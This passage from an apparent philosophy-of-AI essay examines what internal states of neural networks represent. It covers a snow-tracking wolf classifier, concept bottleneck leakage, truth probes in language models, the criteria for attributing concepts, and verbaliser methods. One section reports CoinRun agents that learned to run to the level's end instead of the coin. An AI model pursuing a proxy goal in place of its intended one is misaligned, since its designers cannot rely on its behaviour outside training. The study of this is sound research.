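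The edit also fails the control condition, as any edit to a single on/off unit must. When we switch the unit on, a probe that predicts snow from it changes its probability of snow from 0 to 1. The divergence between the two predictions is infinite, when it should be close to zero.

Harding's test is more useful in a layer that encodes the two properties along separate directions, because a researcher could then correct one and hold the other fixed. Even then, if the corrected property is the one the network is supposed to report, an edit close to the output may improve accuracy just by supplying the answer.

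### What sets off a state and what explains success

The two tests roughly correspond to two families of theory. On Karen Neander's account, a state represents what the part of the system that produces it has the function of responding to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and motion, so in her view the state represents a small dark moving thing. By the same reasoning, the unit represents snow, because the earlier layers pick out snow. Millikan looks at how the rest of the system uses the state. Snapping helps the frog only if the frog catches food, and the output "wolf" is right only if the animal is a wolf, so her approach favours "food" and "wolf" as what the states represent.

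Shea's theory also appears to favour "wolf". It requires a correlation to play an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system performs its task functions, which means that the explanation mustn't depend on a further correlation. The unit is on for 450 of the 500 wolves, and the classifier outputs "wolf" whenever the unit is on, so it labels those 450 correctly. This explanation needs only the unit's correlation with wolves. An explanation based on the unit's correlation with snow works only if we add that most of the wolves stood in snow. Snow does explain how the unit tracks wolves, but it doesn't explain why tracking them leads to correct labels.

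The three criteria can't determine which of the co-occurring properties the network represents, because Harding meant them to suit both families of theory and doesn't explain what an unmediated role would be.

Shea's theory could give a different answer if the unit served more than one purpose. He notes that an early signal in a real brain usually serves several, which would favour "little black thing" over "fly" in the frog's case. Suppose the snow unit also fed a second output that sorted pictures into winter and summer. Its correlation with snow would help explain success at both tasks, but its correlation with wolves wouldn't help explain success at the second.

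The two interpretations also suggest different repairs. An engineer who thinks the unit is a faulty wolf detector might retrain the layers before it, while one who thinks it is a good snow detector might leave it alone and give the final step better evidence about the animal. But either repair could work whether the unit represents wolves or snow, so a successful repair wouldn't show which it represents.

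### A coin at the end of every level

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the same ambiguity in programs that act. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They did this less often if the coin had been in other places in some of their training levels.

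Langosco and colleagues' test shows that the agents hadn't learned to pursue the coin wherever it was, but it doesn't show what any of their internal states represented. An agent might have a state that tracks the coin but has little effect on where the agent goes, or it might have no such state. To find out, a researcher would need to look inside the network and intervene on it.

CoinRun also raises a difficulty for theories that define content by success, because the agent's task function is open to dispute. During training, an agent reached the coin whenever it reached the end of the level. The programmers gave the reward for reaching the coin, so arguably only reaching the coin stabilised the behaviour. If they had instead given it for reaching the end, training could have gone the same way and produced the same weights. A theory that ties content to what was actually rewarded might then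 assign different contents to two identical networks. Some philosophers accept this consequence, and if they are right, no experiment on the finished network alone could reveal the difference.

### When the label says one thing and the unit tracks another

Engineers sometimes try to avoid the ambiguity by deciding in advance what each unit should represent, as in concept bottleneck models. In these models, one part of the network takes a picture and predicts a list of named concepts, such as "white head" and "white feathers", and a later part classifies the picture from that list. People supply the correct answer for each concept during training, so each unit in the list is assigned a concept to represent.

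Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, show that a model can predict one concept from another. When they removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, a model that had learned to describe birds still predicted features of the bill with high confidence. For two of these features, it did so even when they removed the whole head.

They then generated pictures that each contained two to four solid shapes, and made two of the shapes always appear together in training. They tested the models on pictures where the shapes appeared independently.

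| Shapes that always appeared together | Accuracy for the first | Accuracy for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cone and icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% |

A torus is shaped like a ring doughnut, and an icosphere is a ball made of flat triangles. The first model learned to recognise the torus but not the icosphere.

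The accuracies in the table also suggest that the two outputs in each pair gave the same answer nearly every time. If both shapes are present or both are absent, a correct shared answer is right for both outputs. If only one is present, a shared answer is right for one output and wrong for the other. The two accuracies should therefore add up to 100% plus the share of pictures in which the shapes are both present or both absent. If pictures with two, three and four different shapes were equally common, that share would be about 44%, for a total of about 144%. The accuracies in the table add up to between 142.6% and 144.9%.

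This is expected, because the training labels for the two shapes were identical. The engineers could have swapped the names "torus" and "icosphere" without changing anything the model received, so naming an output "icosphere" did nothing to make it track icospheres.

A few pictures that contain only one of the two shapes can help. When the shapes had a correlation of 0.94, a separate model trained to detect icospheres got 71.9% right. Heidemann and colleagues raised this to 80.6% by giving these pictures more weight in training. In another case, with a correlation of 0.89, ordinary test accuracy didn't show that the model had failed to learn the icosphere, because the test pictures had the same correlation as the training pictures. The researchers could see the failure when they removed shapes from pictures or looked separately at pictures with only one of the two shapes.

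Real datasets may not contain enough exceptions for this. Heidemann and colleagues also studied German traffic signs, using 43 concepts, but only 18 of the 903 possible pairs had enough pictures of the required kinds for a comparison. For the numbers 1 and 2, the most strongly correlated of these pairs, the methods seemed to conflict. Judging by separate accuracy figures, the model seemed to have learned "1" better than "2". But erasing the 1 from a sign barely affected either prediction, while erasing the 2 changed both. The researchers suspect that the models also used other features of the signs.

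"Concept leakage" occurs when a concept output carries information beyond its named concept. Correlated labels are one possible cause of such problems, but Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, found that irrelevant parts of a picture can affect a concept prediction even without them. They used pictures of triangles and squares whose shapes were independent of each other, and could change a concept prediction in at least 40% of cases by changing irrelevant parts of the picture. They searched for the most effective changes and set no limit on their size, so many of the edited pictures may have looked nothing like the training data. They report that more limited changes can also alter predictions. These results show that the model is sensitive to irrelevant features, but are weaker evidence that it relies on them when it gets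 ordinary pictures right.

Some models learn their concepts without any concept labels. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that receives pictures of two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. Its designers want the first stage to identify each digit and the second stage to add them. But the model can be right every time if the first stage outputs 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even one. In a version with small digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 unintended solutions if the designers fix the second stage in advance, and about 100,000 if the model has to learn both stages.

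The rival theories would probably give the same answer for this model. Its first stage treats 3 and 7 alike, and whether a digit is odd directly explains why the final answer is right. The state therefore represents "odd", even if the designers meant it to represent "7".

Bortolotti and colleagues mention a driving model that is harder to interpret. It can confuse pedestrians with red lights because the car has to stop for both. Its state might represent pedestrians and be wrong about red lights, or it might represent something to stop for and be right about both. The second reading sounds less contrived than "pedestrian or red light", although it covers the same cases in this task. The difference between the readings matters in situations such as an emergency, when the car may pass a red light but must not hit anyone.

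Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, if a task allows no simple, deterministic solutions other than the intended ones, training recovers the intended concepts and rules. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to recover the intended ones, even with several common remedies.

### Probes for truth

The same problem arises when researchers try to find out what a language model represents as true. They train probes to distinguish the model's internal states for true statements from those for false ones. But true statements also tend to be widely believed and to resemble what people commonly write, so a probe might track any of these three properties.

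In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two existing probing methods on negated statements. Probes that did well on plain statements often did poorly on negated ones. A probe that had only learned which words go together would fail in this way, because "Paris" and "France" are as closely associated in the false statement "Paris is not in France" as in the true statement "Paris is in France". Levinstein and Herrmann also warned that a probe could succeed by tracking a property that merely accompanies truth in the dataset, such as being commonly believed.

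In the same year, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues examined methods that don't use truth labels. These methods give the model each question with two opposite answers and look for a feature that consistently separates the answers. Farquhar and colleagues proved that many features unrelated to knowledge can meet this requirement. In one experiment, they added a sentence to each film review stating, at random, that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The most prominent feature then tracked Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone.

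Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark made some of these explanations less plausible in *The Geometry of Truth*. They included statements whose probability was a poor guide to their truth, and found that probes trained to detect probable text were poor at detecting truth. They also changed the model's internal states along a direction they had found for truth, which made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is strong evidence that the model uses the direction, and that it encodes more than how probable the text is. But their statements were simple and uncontroversial, so almost all the true ones were also commonly believed, and they acknowledged that they couldn't separate truth from common belief.

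To separate truth from common belief, a researcher could use true statements that most people reject and false ones that most people accept. But the model may have learned the popular falsehoods too. If it treats one of them as true, its state might correctly represent that people believe the statement, or mistakenly represent that the statement is true. The example of snow and wolves has the same ambiguity. The researcher could also use stories about characters with mistaken beliefs. If the state follows each character's opinion even when the surrounding text makes clear that the character is wrong, it probably doesn't represent truth.

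### An algorithm that copies the network's mistakes

Matching the network to an algorithm doesn't avoid the choice either. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that almost carries out the circuit for comparing two pairs, but treats one kind of mismatched pair as a match. The network seems to misrepresent that pair if we take it to be carrying out the circuit imperfectly. But an algorithm that makes the same mistake would fit the network perfectly, and if the network is carrying out that algorithm, its states misrepresent nothing.

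Suppose the second pair shows two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown, and the network wrongly treats a frown followed by a smile as a match. It gets 12 of the 16 possible inputs right. If we copy the network's state for the second pair from each of the 16 inputs into each of the 16 runs, the original circuit predicts the network's answer in 192 of the 256 cases, while the algorithm with the built-in mistake predicts it in all 256.

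In this second algorithm, the variable for the faces is 1 whenever the first face is no happier than the second, that is, when both frown, both smile, or a frown comes before a smile. So the state may misrepresent whether the faces match, or correctly represent that the first is no happier than the second. These two contents are about equally simple, so a preference for simple algorithms does little to exclude the second.

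Geiger and colleagues give two reasons why the less accurate match might be the better explanation. First, a larger system might treat the network's wrong answers as errors and tend to correct them, in which case the original circuit describes what the network is moving towards. Second, a simpler algorithm may predict more about new situations. They conclude that misrepresentation seems possible only if we can sometimes prefer an algorithm that fits the network less accurately.

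The first reason is hard to apply to a network that has finished training, because nothing corrects it any more. We could train the wolf classifier further on the 400 new pictures, which would penalise it for calling a husky in snow a wolf. But training could reduce the penalty by changing either what switches the unit on or how the output uses the unit. The correction would therefore show that the output was wrong, which everyone already accepted, but not whether the unit was wrong too.

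### Evidence that narrows the choice

Researchers can still rule out many contents. New pictures, such as grey snow at dusk and white sand at noon, could show whether the unit responds to snow or just to pale pixels. If it activates for the sand but not the snow, "snow" seems a poor description of what activates it. Such tests also bear on how far from the network the content lies, since snow affects the unit only through light, a camera, pixels and earlier layers. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that theories based purely on information tend to place content at the wrong point in such a chain and don't fully solve the problem of error. They suggest adding an appeal to function to these theories, or perhaps replacing them with theories based on function.

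It also helps to look for a separate state that tracks the rival property. A larger classifier might have one state that follows snow and another that follows the animal's shape, both feeding a third state that controls the output. Interventions might show that the third state combines the two clues and changes when either is strong enough. In that network, the first state is much more likely to represent snow, because the third is a better candidate for "wolf". The original classifier has only one unit between the picture and the answer, which is a large part of why it is so hard to tell what that unit represents.

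Some properties occur together in every possible picture. Every polygon with three sides also has three angles, so no set of polygons can separate the two properties. A researcher might still find out whether the network computes its answer from sides or from angles, but philosophers disagree about whether the way a state arises determines what it represents. Other properties could occur separately but never do in the situations the network meets. Artificial pictures that separate them would show what the network does outside those situations, but a theory that bases content on the network's history might not count that behaviour as evidence about what the network represents.

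Harding accepts that correlated properties can leave content indeterminate, and also treats representation as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on what we want to explain. For the original classifier, we already know that the unit responds to snow, that the classifier uses the unit to identify wolves, and that the classifier gets huskies in snow wrong. Someone might decide to change the classifier after seeing more data, but the data wouldn't settle whether "represents" should apply to what activates the unit or to what makes its use successful.

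## Whether the attribution implies that the model uses concepts

A researcher needs the concept of snow to say that a unit represents snow. This does not show that the network has the concept too, though the two are easily confused. The claim that attributing content "presupposes concepts" could be about the researcher or the network. If it is about the researcher, it is almost trivial, since nobody can state a content without understanding the words. Whether the network needs concepts is a question about what it can do, and few of the experiments described so far tested that.

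Using a concept to describe what an animal represents also doesn't imply that the animal has the concept. A neuroscientist who says that cells in a rat's hippocampus represent the animal's location needs the concept of a location. Whether the rat has that concept depends on what else it can do with the information.

### Content without concepts

Philosophers call a state's content nonconceptual if a creature can be in the state without having the concepts needed to specify that content. Gareth Evans introduced the idea in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), mainly to describe perception. One argument for it is that infants and many animals perceive distances and shapes but seem to lack the concepts we use to describe what they perceive. Another is that adults can see far more shades of colour than they have concepts for.

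John McDowell replied that a person looking at a shade can think of it as "that shade", which is a sort of concept. His opponents answer that she can form this thought only because she already sees the shade, so the thought can't explain how her experience came to be about it. But McDowell was concerned with experiences that give a person reasons for her beliefs. A unit in an image classifier doesn't give anyone reasons in that sense, so someone could accept his view of experience and still allow nonconceptual content in a network.

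None of Harding's three criteria for representation requires a system to use a property in more than one way. The snow unit only determines whether the output is "wolf" or "husky". The classifier can't register that snow is cold or that it has melted. If the unit represents snow, it does so in a system without the concept of snow. Anyone who reserves "represent" for concept users would need another word for states that track a property, guide behaviour and are sometimes wrong.

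### Marks of a concept, and how to test for them

There is no agreed definition of a concept, but several criteria recur in the literature, and researchers can test whether a network meets each one.

The best-known condition for having concepts is being able to recombine them. Under Evans's generality constraint, someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Boge (2023), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, takes an example from Elisabeth Camp, who imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and treats a third dog only as a threat. The first dog seems to have separate representations of the other two dogs and of the two roles, and to combine them in different ways. A researcher could test a network for this ability by finding the vehicles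 for two properties that never occurred together in training, then checking whether both vehicles appear, with their usual effects, when the properties do occur together.

Othello-GPT passes a limited version of this test. When Li and colleagues edited its internal states to match boards that no legal game could produce, its predicted moves fitted those boards. So the model could combine its states for individual squares in new arrangements.

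Another mark of a concept is that it can be used without the input that usually triggers it. A person can think about snow in July. Camp points out that many animals can represent places they can't currently perceive and reach them by new routes. In a language model, the obvious trigger for a "snow" state is the word "snow". A researcher could give the model a text that implies snow without mentioning it, check whether the same state appears, and edit that state to see whether the model's answers change.

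A concept should also be reusable across tasks. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, cites transfer learning, in which developers adapt a network trained for one task to another with relatively little new data. This works well, so the network must have learned more than quirks of its first dataset. But adapting a network usually changes its weights. The evidence would be stronger if a researcher edited the same direction in one finished model during several tasks, and each output changed as expected if the direction had the proposed content.

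The last mark of a concept is a role in inference. A person can conclude from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" that Abe flies. Suppose a model receives these sentences together with "No penguin flies", and a researcher replaces its state for "sparrow" in the sentence about Abe with its state for "penguin". If these states play a role in inference, the model should conclude that Abe doesn't fly. The researcher should repeat the test with invented animals, because the model could have learned from its training text that sparrows fly.

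Researchers disagree about how much of this a system needs. Boge describes a modest standard proposed by Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, who drew on Irene Pepperberg's experiments with a parrot called Alex. Alex could say whether two objects had the same colour or shape, even if he hadn't seen them before. Newen and Bartels require a "minimal semantic net". To have the concept of red, for example, a creature must also have concepts of a contrasting colour and of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that it can combine with the colours. The wolf classifier has one unit between the picture and the answer, so it fails even this standard.

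### Shea's two kinds of computation

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, offers a way to connect these marks to the steps inside a network. He calls a computational step faithful to content if true inputs lead to outputs that are true or likely to be true. A content-specific step is faithful only because of what its particular inputs and outputs represent. Moving directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is such a step. It works because dogs bark, and it can't be used to draw a conclusion from "Polly is a parrot".

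The inference about Abe the sparrow is non-content-specific because its reliability doesn't depend on what the terms represent. It would work equally well for meerkats and skittishness. Such an inference needn't use variables like *x*. This one is about sparrows and flying, but the reasoner treats these contents the same way as any others.

Shea's main example from machine learning is a program that learns a video game and records every situation it encounters, along with the rewards that followed. In a new situation, it estimates the value of an action by averaging the results from similar past situations, giving more weight to the most similar. It calculates similarity the same way for all situations. A basic image classifier, by contrast, learns to map one region of its input space to "train" and another to "cherry", and the second mapping can't be inferred from the first.

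Content-specific steps are quick to run, but a network needs a lot of training to acquire them, and learning new ones can overwrite the old. A general procedure can handle something new straight away, but it has to search all of memory for the relevant information, and that search grows as memory does.

According to Shea, concepts connect the two kinds of computation. Experience links a person's concept of a cat to certain shapes and textures, so seeing them makes her think "that's a cat". This step is content-specific. She can then use the same concept in an inference that would work for any animal. Some direct steps between concepts are also content-specific, such as the one from "whale" to "mammal".

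This makes recombination less decisive as evidence of concepts. Shea notes that a system can build representations from reusable parts and still learn a separate response to each combination. On his account, a single vehicle that takes part in both kinds of step would be evidence for a concept. The snow unit takes part in only one kind, since the step from snow to "wolf" works only because of where people photographed wolves.

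### Applying the distinction to transformers

Shea treated the question of which steps in a trained network are content-specific as an empirical one. The evidence he had in 2021 suggested that the layers of image classifiers are mostly content-specific, since they seem to turn particular arrangements of edges into particular shapes. He also cited signs that some transformer components specialise in more general operations, such as attending to the grammatical object of a sentence or tracking which expressions refer to the same thing.

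We can't tell from the architecture alone whether a model uses concepts. Every network multiplies and adds in the same way for all inputs, but Shea's distinction applies to the patterns of activity that carry content, not to the arithmetic. An attention head computes one vector for the current token and another for each earlier token, scores each earlier token by how well its vector matches the current token's, and copies information mainly from the tokens with the highest scores. This resembles the game-playing program's search for similar situations, but training determines how the head computes the vectors, and it could produce a content-specific head that finds "Paris" only when the current token is "France".

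Some heads seem to carry out general steps. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. They also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the step can't depend on what the tokens mean. Shea had described GPT-3, an earlier language model, as handling examples in its prompt through learned responses to what are in effect very long inputs. Induction heads suggest that at least part of the process works differently.

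Copying a token falls well short of reasoning with a concept. A head that copies the right name may do so for any name, whereas each feature Munigety found in his experiments on sentences about Mary and John responded to one particular name. A model can therefore contain both a general copying step and a name-specific step without any one representation taking part in both. To find a concept in Shea's sense, a researcher would have to trace one vehicle from the inputs that activate it into a general procedure, and show by intervention that it matters in both places.

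### Unit tests for concepts

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) based experiments on criteria from Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts. Fodor held that concepts are parts from which thoughts are built and that they cause other mental states. Lovering and Pavlick generated pictures of 18 classes with made-up names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges.

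Of the five image networks tested, three were pretrained on other pictures and two were trained only on this task. Linear classifiers on each network's final state predicted the class, and linear probes tested for the individual properties.

| What Lovering and Pavlick did | Result |
|---|---|
| Changed one property of a picture and kept the rest the same | About 98% of class labels correct |
| Trained a probe for a property on some classes and tested it on others | About 75% correct after training on one class for each value of the property, and higher after training on most classes |
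| Removed one property from the state and ran the probes again | The probes mostly lost that property and kept the others |
| Removed one property from the state and checked the predicted class | The predictions still matched the removed property far more often than chance, in all five networks |

In the second test, guessing would be right 33% of the time for layout or shape and 50% for the outline. In a harder version of the first test, each class had its own colour in 99% of the training pictures. The pretrained networks still labelled about 75% of pictures correctly when colour was no longer a clue, while guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

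The second and third results show recombination by the researchers' probe, which learned "vertical" from ovals and could also find it in rectangles. The probe may use information that the network's own classification ignores. Only the fourth test bears on whether the network uses these properties. After the researchers removed the layout, the classifier could still tell a horizontal row from a vertical column. It should have lost this ability if it recognised a "dax" by combining "oval", "horizontal" and "clean".

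Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks might represent both the separate properties and the whole combination, but use only the combination to choose a label. With a fixed set of 18 classes, using the separate properties would bring a network little benefit. The removal may also have failed, because it took out only the single most informative direction and the classifier could have used others to identify the layout. When the researchers removed more directions, performance on every property got worse, which also counts as a failure but could have come from general damage.

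The study also looked at earlier layers, in case the networks combined the properties before the final one. Probes could recognise the separate properties at earlier layers than whole classes, as this hypothesis predicts. But the property probes and the class probe often made different mistakes, except near the final layer. For example, when the property probes mistook an oval for a rectangle, the class probe often made some other error. That might mean there was no causal link, or only that all the probes were guessing when the information was poor. Overall, the study is good evidence that separate properties can be read from these networks, but weak evidence about whether the networks combine them.

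### Concept-like structure in language models

Language models are more promising candidates, because text constantly combines the same words in new ways. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a reverse dictionary test in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. The model receives a description of the Earth's natural satellite, for example, and has to produce the word "moon". The prompt began with other descriptions paired with their words. LLaMA3-70B, an openly available language model, gave the exact word 79.5% of the time after one such example and 89.5% after 24.

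To check that the model wasn't simply copying, they included the description it would later be tested on as an example, but paired it with a meaningless string or a wrong word. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong answer. As they added correct examples for other things, it increasingly gave the right word.

With one example in the prompt, the pattern of similarities among the model's internal states for different things had a correlation of 0.80 with the pattern produced by 120 examples. With 24 examples, the correlation was 0.97. The states also matched people's judgements of similarity in word meaning more closely than older methods did. Their correlation with those judgements was 0.78, while a standard set of word vectors reached 0.46. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, the states predicted 52.4% of their choices, compared with 43.5% for the word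 vectors and about 33% for guessing.

These results are some evidence of use away from the usual trigger, because the model reached a stable state for the moon without seeing the word. They are weaker evidence of reuse, because Xu and colleagues varied the examples but always recorded the model's states during the same task. They found that models whose similarities were closer to LLaMA3-70B's also did better on tests of language understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. But larger models or better training data could produce both the closer match and the higher scores, without one causing the other. Intervening on these states during a reasoning task would test reuse more directly.

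Diera and Scherp's probes for synonyms and antonyms found information that a system with concepts would need, but the study didn't test whether the model uses that information to draw conclusions.

### Functional concept proxies

Boge argues that networks develop functional concept proxies, a position between crediting them with concepts and dismissing them as curve fitting. A functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, is anything in a system that plays the same causal role as a concept in every task in the set, but not in at least one task outside it.

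Boge gives two main reasons for not calling a network's representations concepts. The first is that using a concept sometimes involves conscious thought, as when someone pictures a triangle and changes the lengths of its sides to see what follows. He sees little evidence that current networks are conscious. The second is that people can keep enriching a concept. A student may start a course on epigenetics knowing only that the word sounds like "genetics", and end it having connected the concept with diabetes and antibiotics. Boge doubts that a network trained on a single objective acquires this flexibility.

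The argument about flexibility seems less persuasive for language models than for image classifiers. Predicting the next word of a textbook on epigenetics may require many of the connections a student learns, and developers also train these models on other objectives afterwards. Boge himself expects concept attribution to become easier to defend as systems handle more kinds of input.

His definition is also very permissive. He accepts that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for the concept of a person, though only because engineers built it in. The definition doesn't specify what a proxy represents. The snow unit stands in for the concept of a wolf only as long as wolves appear in snow and huskies don't, so it could be a proxy for "wolf" while representing snow. Calling a state a proxy is a useful way to describe how far it can stand in for a concept, but we still have to work out its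 content.

### Patterns that people have no concept for

Sometimes the researcher lacks the concept. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues. Machine learning researchers speak of a Clever Hans problem when a model relies on clues that won't work in other settings, as the wolf classifier does. Boge calls the opposite case the Actually Smart Hans problem, in which a model succeeds by finding a pattern that does work in other settings, but no human can recognise the pattern or has a concept for it. The model's predictions would then be reliable, but scientists wouldn't understand why.

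A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues illustrates this possibility. It used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. For example, noise too faint for people to notice made one classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues altered a whole training set in this way and changed the labels to match. They might slightly alter a picture of a dog to make an existing classifier classify it as a cat, then label the picture "cat". Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, but a new classifier trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

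From the tiny changes, the new classifier must have learned a pattern that also occurs in real pictures of cats. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features because they help to predict the class but small changes easily disrupt them. A "feature" here is a property of the picture, not something inside the network that represents it. Freiesleben concludes from this work that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a network can exploit correlations people don't notice. It doesn't test whether the network can use those patterns for anything except classification.

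Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses "non-conceptual content" for cases in which an internal state either represents nothing or represents something that people can't grasp. This sense differs from the one that comes from Evans, and content can be nonconceptual in either sense without being so in the other. A pattern in the fur of cats may be non-conceptual in Räz's sense because we lack a concept for it, while the snow unit's content is nonconceptual in Evans's sense because the classifier lacks a concept for it.

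### What a label or a single unit can show

Researchers may attribute the wrong concept to a network even when they have a suitable one. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes its links to other concepts. For example, the meaning of "cat" includes that cats are animals and usually have fur. Most methods for finding concepts in networks define or recognise each concept by a limited set of examples, and many meanings fit the same examples. A researcher may see an aeroplane when the network is responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both people and language models can make this mistake when they label what a network represents.

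Räz relates the problem to W. V. O. Quine's argument that a speaker's use of a word never fully determines what the word refers to. The argument shows that a well-fitting label is poor evidence that a network uses a particular concept. It can't by itself show that networks lack concepts, because it applies to people as well.

Räz is more optimistic about relations between concepts. A network trained to recognise scenes developed units that respond to aeroplanes, which weren't among its labels, because aeroplanes are useful for recognising hangars and airfields. He takes such cases as evidence that networks learn some of the inferential links that make up a concept's meaning. But in Shea's terms, the step from "aeroplane" to "hangar" is content-specific, like the step from snow to "wolf". The example shows that a network can use one state for several classifications, which is part of reuse,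 but not that it can reason about aeroplanes.

Räz recommends reducing the uncertainty by checking whether several methods with different assumptions find the same concept, and by testing the methods on artificial datasets that label the intermediate concepts as well as the classes. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a source of error, such as a set of pictures in which every aeroplane is both shiny and tube-shaped.

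Freiesleben's doubts are about where a network stores concepts. For a part of the network to store a concept, he requires that it be active for instances of the concept, and that removing or changing it remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. He argues that single units rarely meet these requirements. In network dissection, a unit counts as a match if its active region and the outlined object overlap by at least 4% of their combined area. If each covers 100 pixels, they need to share only about 8. The best examples reach about 30%, or about 46 shared pixels for regions of the same size.

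In the network with the most matches, up to 37 units counted as aeroplane detectors, and only about a quarter of the available concepts matched any unit. In a later study, removing units reduced accuracy on individual classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably do little harm. That doesn't follow if the units can compensate for each other, because removing all of them could then do much more damage than removing a few.

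His argument against labelling single units is strong, but it doesn't settle whether the network uses concepts. Shea takes the vehicles in these networks to be patterns across many units, and Evans's constraint doesn't require a concept to have its own unit. Conversely, a unit that matched "snow" perfectly and was essential to the output could still have only one use.

### Abilities without a matching feature

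Much recent interpretability research is meant to explain a model by listing its features and what each one represents. This approach assumes that each piece of information or goal a model has is represented by its own feature. Daniel Dennett questioned a similar assumption in the philosophy of mind. He argued that some representation is tacit, meaning that a system behaves as though it had certain information even though no separate part of it encodes that information.

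Suppose a chess program looks up the rule for how knights move. It then has to apply the rule, and if applying a rule always required looking up another, the program would never move. At some point it must be built to apply a rule without looking up another. A program may also choose one move over another because a search through thousands of later positions gave that move a better score. The whole search explains the choice, and there may be no state that represents the reason for it.

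Shea similarly distinguishes explicit representations, which a system computes with, from information stored implicitly in a network's weights, as the network's tendency to go from one state to another. For example, a model might treat whales as mammals because its state for "whale" leads directly to its state for "mammal", even though it has no state that represents the fact that whales are mammals.

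A model may have an ability even if researchers search for the corresponding feature and don't find one. It could also behave as if it had a concept only because several separate mechanisms together produce the right answers. Similarly, many animals behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but they don't need a representation of that goal to do so.

Whether a model counts as having a concept depends on the theory of concepts. Räz links concepts to abilities, so a model with all the right abilities might qualify however it produced them. Shea requires the same representation to be used in different computations. A model that answers every question about snow correctly, but uses unrelated mechanisms for weather reports and skiing advice, could therefore have the concept of snow on Räz's view but not on Shea's. The two views would also lead researchers to expect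 different results from an intervention, since a single edit could change the model's answers on both subjects only if those answers relied on a shared representation.

### Which claims need more evidence

Saying that a state represents or misrepresents X leaves open whether the model uses concepts, even if X is a sophisticated property. Othello-GPT's states can represent which discs belong to the current player without the model having a general concept of ownership. The model can combine squares in new ways, which is one mark of concept use, but the experiments tested this ability only on legal moves, and the probes found a separate direction for each square. Researchers can also explain a model's errors or change its output without deciding whether it uses concepts.

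Showing that a model has the concept of X takes more evidence than showing that one of its states represents X. At a minimum, the state should keep its role in unfamiliar combinations and in more than one task, and editing it should have the predicted effect each time. To say that the model inferred something from X, a researcher also needs evidence that the same step works for other contents. Correct answers alone are not enough, because the model may have learned those particular answers.

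Whether a model has a concept or only represents a property in one task affects what we can safely predict about it. Suppose a direction in a language model distinguishes true from false answers to geography questions, and changing it changes those answers. This is evidence that the direction represents truth, or something close to it, in that task. Someone who credits the model with a concept of truth would also expect the direction to matter when the model evaluates an argument or plans what to tell a user. Without experiments on those tasks, there is little reason to rely on the direction to detect lies in them.

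## Having a language model describe the internal state

Researchers can have a language model, called a verbaliser, describe an internal state in words, without first choosing a property to test for. The verbaliser might write that the text is a legal contract or that the next line will end in "rabbit". But language models can write something plausible about almost anything, so researchers have to find out how much of a description comes from the state.

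### Untrained verbalisers

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both introduced in 2024, use a language model to describe internal states without training it to do so. Both methods insert an activation into the model and prompt it for a description (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*). A researcher runs the model on a text and saves its internal state at one token. She then runs it on a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "The meaning of X is", replaces the state at X with the saved one, and lets the model continue. If the saved state came from the end of "the Eiffel Tower", the model might write "a landmark in Paris".

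Having a language model describe an internal state is mechanically an interchange intervention, but researchers use the result differently. In a test of causal abstraction, they predict the answer before making the swap, so the prediction can fail. When they ask for a description, they make no prediction and treat whatever the model writes as the finding.

Familiar word associations can also override the inserted state in the model's description, as in a study Gong and colleagues cite. If the original text was about a blue banana, for instance, the model might describe a yellow one.

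### Training a model to answer questions about states

In 2024 Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions about a model's internal states in natural language. They recorded a model's states during conversations in which it had been told how to behave, for example to talk like a pirate. They then trained a second model to answer questions about those states, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", using correct answers that came from the instructions.

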